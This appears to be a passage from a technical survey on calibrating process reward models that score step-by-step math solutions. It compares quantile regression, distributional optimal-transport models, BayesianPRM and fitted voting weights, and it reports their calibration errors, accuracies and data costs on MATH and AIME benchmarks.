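For the correction, Park and colleagues sampled from the deployed policy eight solutions to each of 500 MATH training problems, then had the policy complete every prefix of those solutions eight times. They fine-tuned a small number of weights added to the judge, using quantile regression to predict the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of the success probability.

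For percentile β, the training loss is β times the error if the prediction is too low and (1 − β) times the error if it is too high. At the 10th percentile, an overestimate of 0.1 adds 0.09 to the loss, and an underestimate of the same size adds 0.01. The judge therefore learns a cautious estimate that the true probability should exceed about 90% of the time. This estimate was used to set the number of samples.

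Simpler methods, such as temperature scaling, apply the same adjustment to every score. They worked fairly well for a policy like Llama-3.2-1B, whose scores were consistently too high on MATH500, but did badly when a correction learned on MATH was applied to AIME. Quantile regression uses the judge's internal representation of the problem and the steps, so it can lower a score of 0.8 more on a hard problem than on an easy one.

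Still, the very low errors on AIME are weak evidence that a judge can tell good steps from bad ones. Llama-3.2-1B succeeded on only 0.4% of its attempts there, so a judge could be well calibrated by scoring every prefix near zero.

### Predicting a whole distribution

Quantile regression can produce contradictory predictions, such as a 70th percentile of 0.65 and an 80th percentile of 0.60. *Distributional Process Reward Models* (Ma, Hadfield-Menell and Greenewald, 2026) prevents this with optimal transport, the mathematics of turning one distribution into another with the least movement. For a single quantity such as a success probability, the optimal mapping always keeps values in order. The paper's network is built to preserve this order, so its prediction can't fall as the percentile rises. It can also predict any percentile without retraining.

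A full distribution is useful because an average can hide difficult cases. Suppose a policy's success probability on a problem is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.9. The average is 0.5, and for that value the formula gives 7 samples for a 99% chance of at least one correct solution. But if the true probability is 0.1, all seven samples fail almost half the time, so the overall chance of a correct solution is only 76%. Ma and colleagues average the chance of success over the whole distribution, which gives 38 samples for the same 99% target.

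On MATH problems, with ReasonEval-7B judging Llama-3.2-1B, their method reduced the calibration error from 0.480 to 0.145, compared with 0.378 for quantile regression. This comparison gives the new method an advantage because the test set included problems used for calibration, and the quantile regression was a simplified version that trained only one linear layer. With Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B judging the same policy, the simplified version reached an error of 0.384, while Park and colleagues' fine-tuned version reached 0.094, although the starting errors also differed.

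The method could also make calibration worse. On AIME, with Math-Shepherd's judge and R1-Qwen-7B, it raised the calibration error from 0.22 to 0.55, and the simplified quantile regression raised it to 0.44. Both learned their corrections on MATH, so rollouts from the right policy don't guarantee a good correction on a new kind of problem.

### Lowering scores without new rollouts

Qiao and colleagues' method, BayesianPRM, needs no rollouts from the deployed policy. It replaces the judge's single score with several, from separate output layers on the same model. A small network, trained on the 20% of the data held out from the judge's training, learns how much weight to give each score for a given prefix. The method then shifts weight towards the lower scores by multiplying each score's weight by exp(−r/β), where r is the score and β controls the strength of the shift.

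When β = 0.2 and two equally trusted scores are 0.9 and 0.5, the higher score gets only 12% of the weight, so the final score is 0.55 instead of the plain average of 0.70.

Qiao and colleagues tested this on four sets of problems with images, using InternVL3-8B as the policy. The average calibration error fell from 0.257 for a standard judge to 0.186. Best-of-16 accuracy rose from 55.0% to 56.5%, compared with 54.3% for majority voting. Removing either the trust network or the shift towards lower scores lowered accuracy by 0.6 to 0.8 points. These differences are similar in size to the variation between training runs on a single benchmark.

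The shift depends on how much the output layers' scores disagree, which doesn't measure the difference between policies. If a strong model completes a prefix 80% of the time and the deployed one 30%, output layers that have all learned the strong model's labels perfectly will all give 0.8, and the final score will be 0.8 whatever the value of β. BayesianPRM therefore makes scores more cautious in general, but it can't determine how much weaker a particular policy is.

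### When a new scale changes the answer

Rescaling scores without changing their order can't change which solution best-of-N selects if it ranks solutions by their last or lowest step score, but it can if the ranking uses the product of the step scores. Park and colleagues used calibrated scores only to set the number of samples and ranked solutions with the original judge.

ReasonEval-7B shows why that ranking matters. Its scores were fairly well calibrated even before recalibration, but when it chose among 64 solutions, R1-Llama-8B's accuracy on MATH500 fell to 53.0%, from 67.3% for a single attempt. When calibrated scores set the number of solutions, accuracy was 61.4%, probably because the judge had fewer to choose from.

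Rescaling has more effect in weighted voting, where each solution votes for its answer. Kuang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Aggregation of LLM and PRM Signals for Efficient Test-Time Scaling*, found that a solution with a low score should count against its answer. Their most successful weight is

log(r / (1 − r)) − log(b / (1 − b))

where r is the judge's score and b is a threshold fitted to the particular policy and judge. In the pens problem, suppose one solution reaches 29 with a score of 0.9 and three reach 15 with 0.4 each. Adding up the raw scores favours 15, by 1.2 to 0.9. With b = 0.5, the total is about 2.2 for 29 and −1.2 for 15.

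Across 35 combinations of policy and judge, this voting method did better than voting with raw scores while using about 37% of the computation on MATH and 21% on MATH500. The benefit varied widely. With a Llama-based judge trained on Mistral's solutions, average accuracy on MATH rose from 59.4% to 62.6%, and two DeepSeek reasoning models gained the most. With a judge trained on PRM800K, average accuracy rose only from 57.4% to 57.6%. Fitting the threshold requires problems with known answers, but not step labels or rollouts from partial solutions.

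### Costs compared with new states

The corrections need different things from the deployed policy:

| Correction | Needed from the deployed policy | New labels or answers |
|---|---|---|
| Importance weights | its probabilities for the old examples | none |
| DIAL | unlabelled outputs | none |
| Quantile regression or optimal transport | solutions and rollouts from their prefixes | checkable final answers |
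| BayesianPRM | nothing | none |
| Fitted voting weights | complete solutions | known final answers |

Calibration uses the same kind of data as training a new judge with Monte Carlo labels, but far less of it. Park and colleagues use 4,000 solutions to 500 problems. If each solution has ten steps, the rollouts contain about as much text as 144,000 complete solutions. Labelling the 440,000 solutions in *Math-Shepherd* the same way would take more than 100 times as much text. But a developer has to repeat the calibration for every policy, and during reinforcement learning it goes out of date as the policy changes. Fitting voting weights requires less generated text: 32,000 complete solutions for 1,000 MATH problems.

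Collecting new states during reinforcement learning may take even less work than reweighting if a program can check the answers, since PRIME updates its judge without extra rollouts. Reweighting saves the most work when people have to provide the labels. In each round, Ackermann and colleagues reused 278,496 labelled pairs, but had to calculate their probabilities under the new policy and retrain the judge. A developer who suspects that particular mistakes are missing from the old data could use some of the time saved to label a few hundred of the policy's own solutions.
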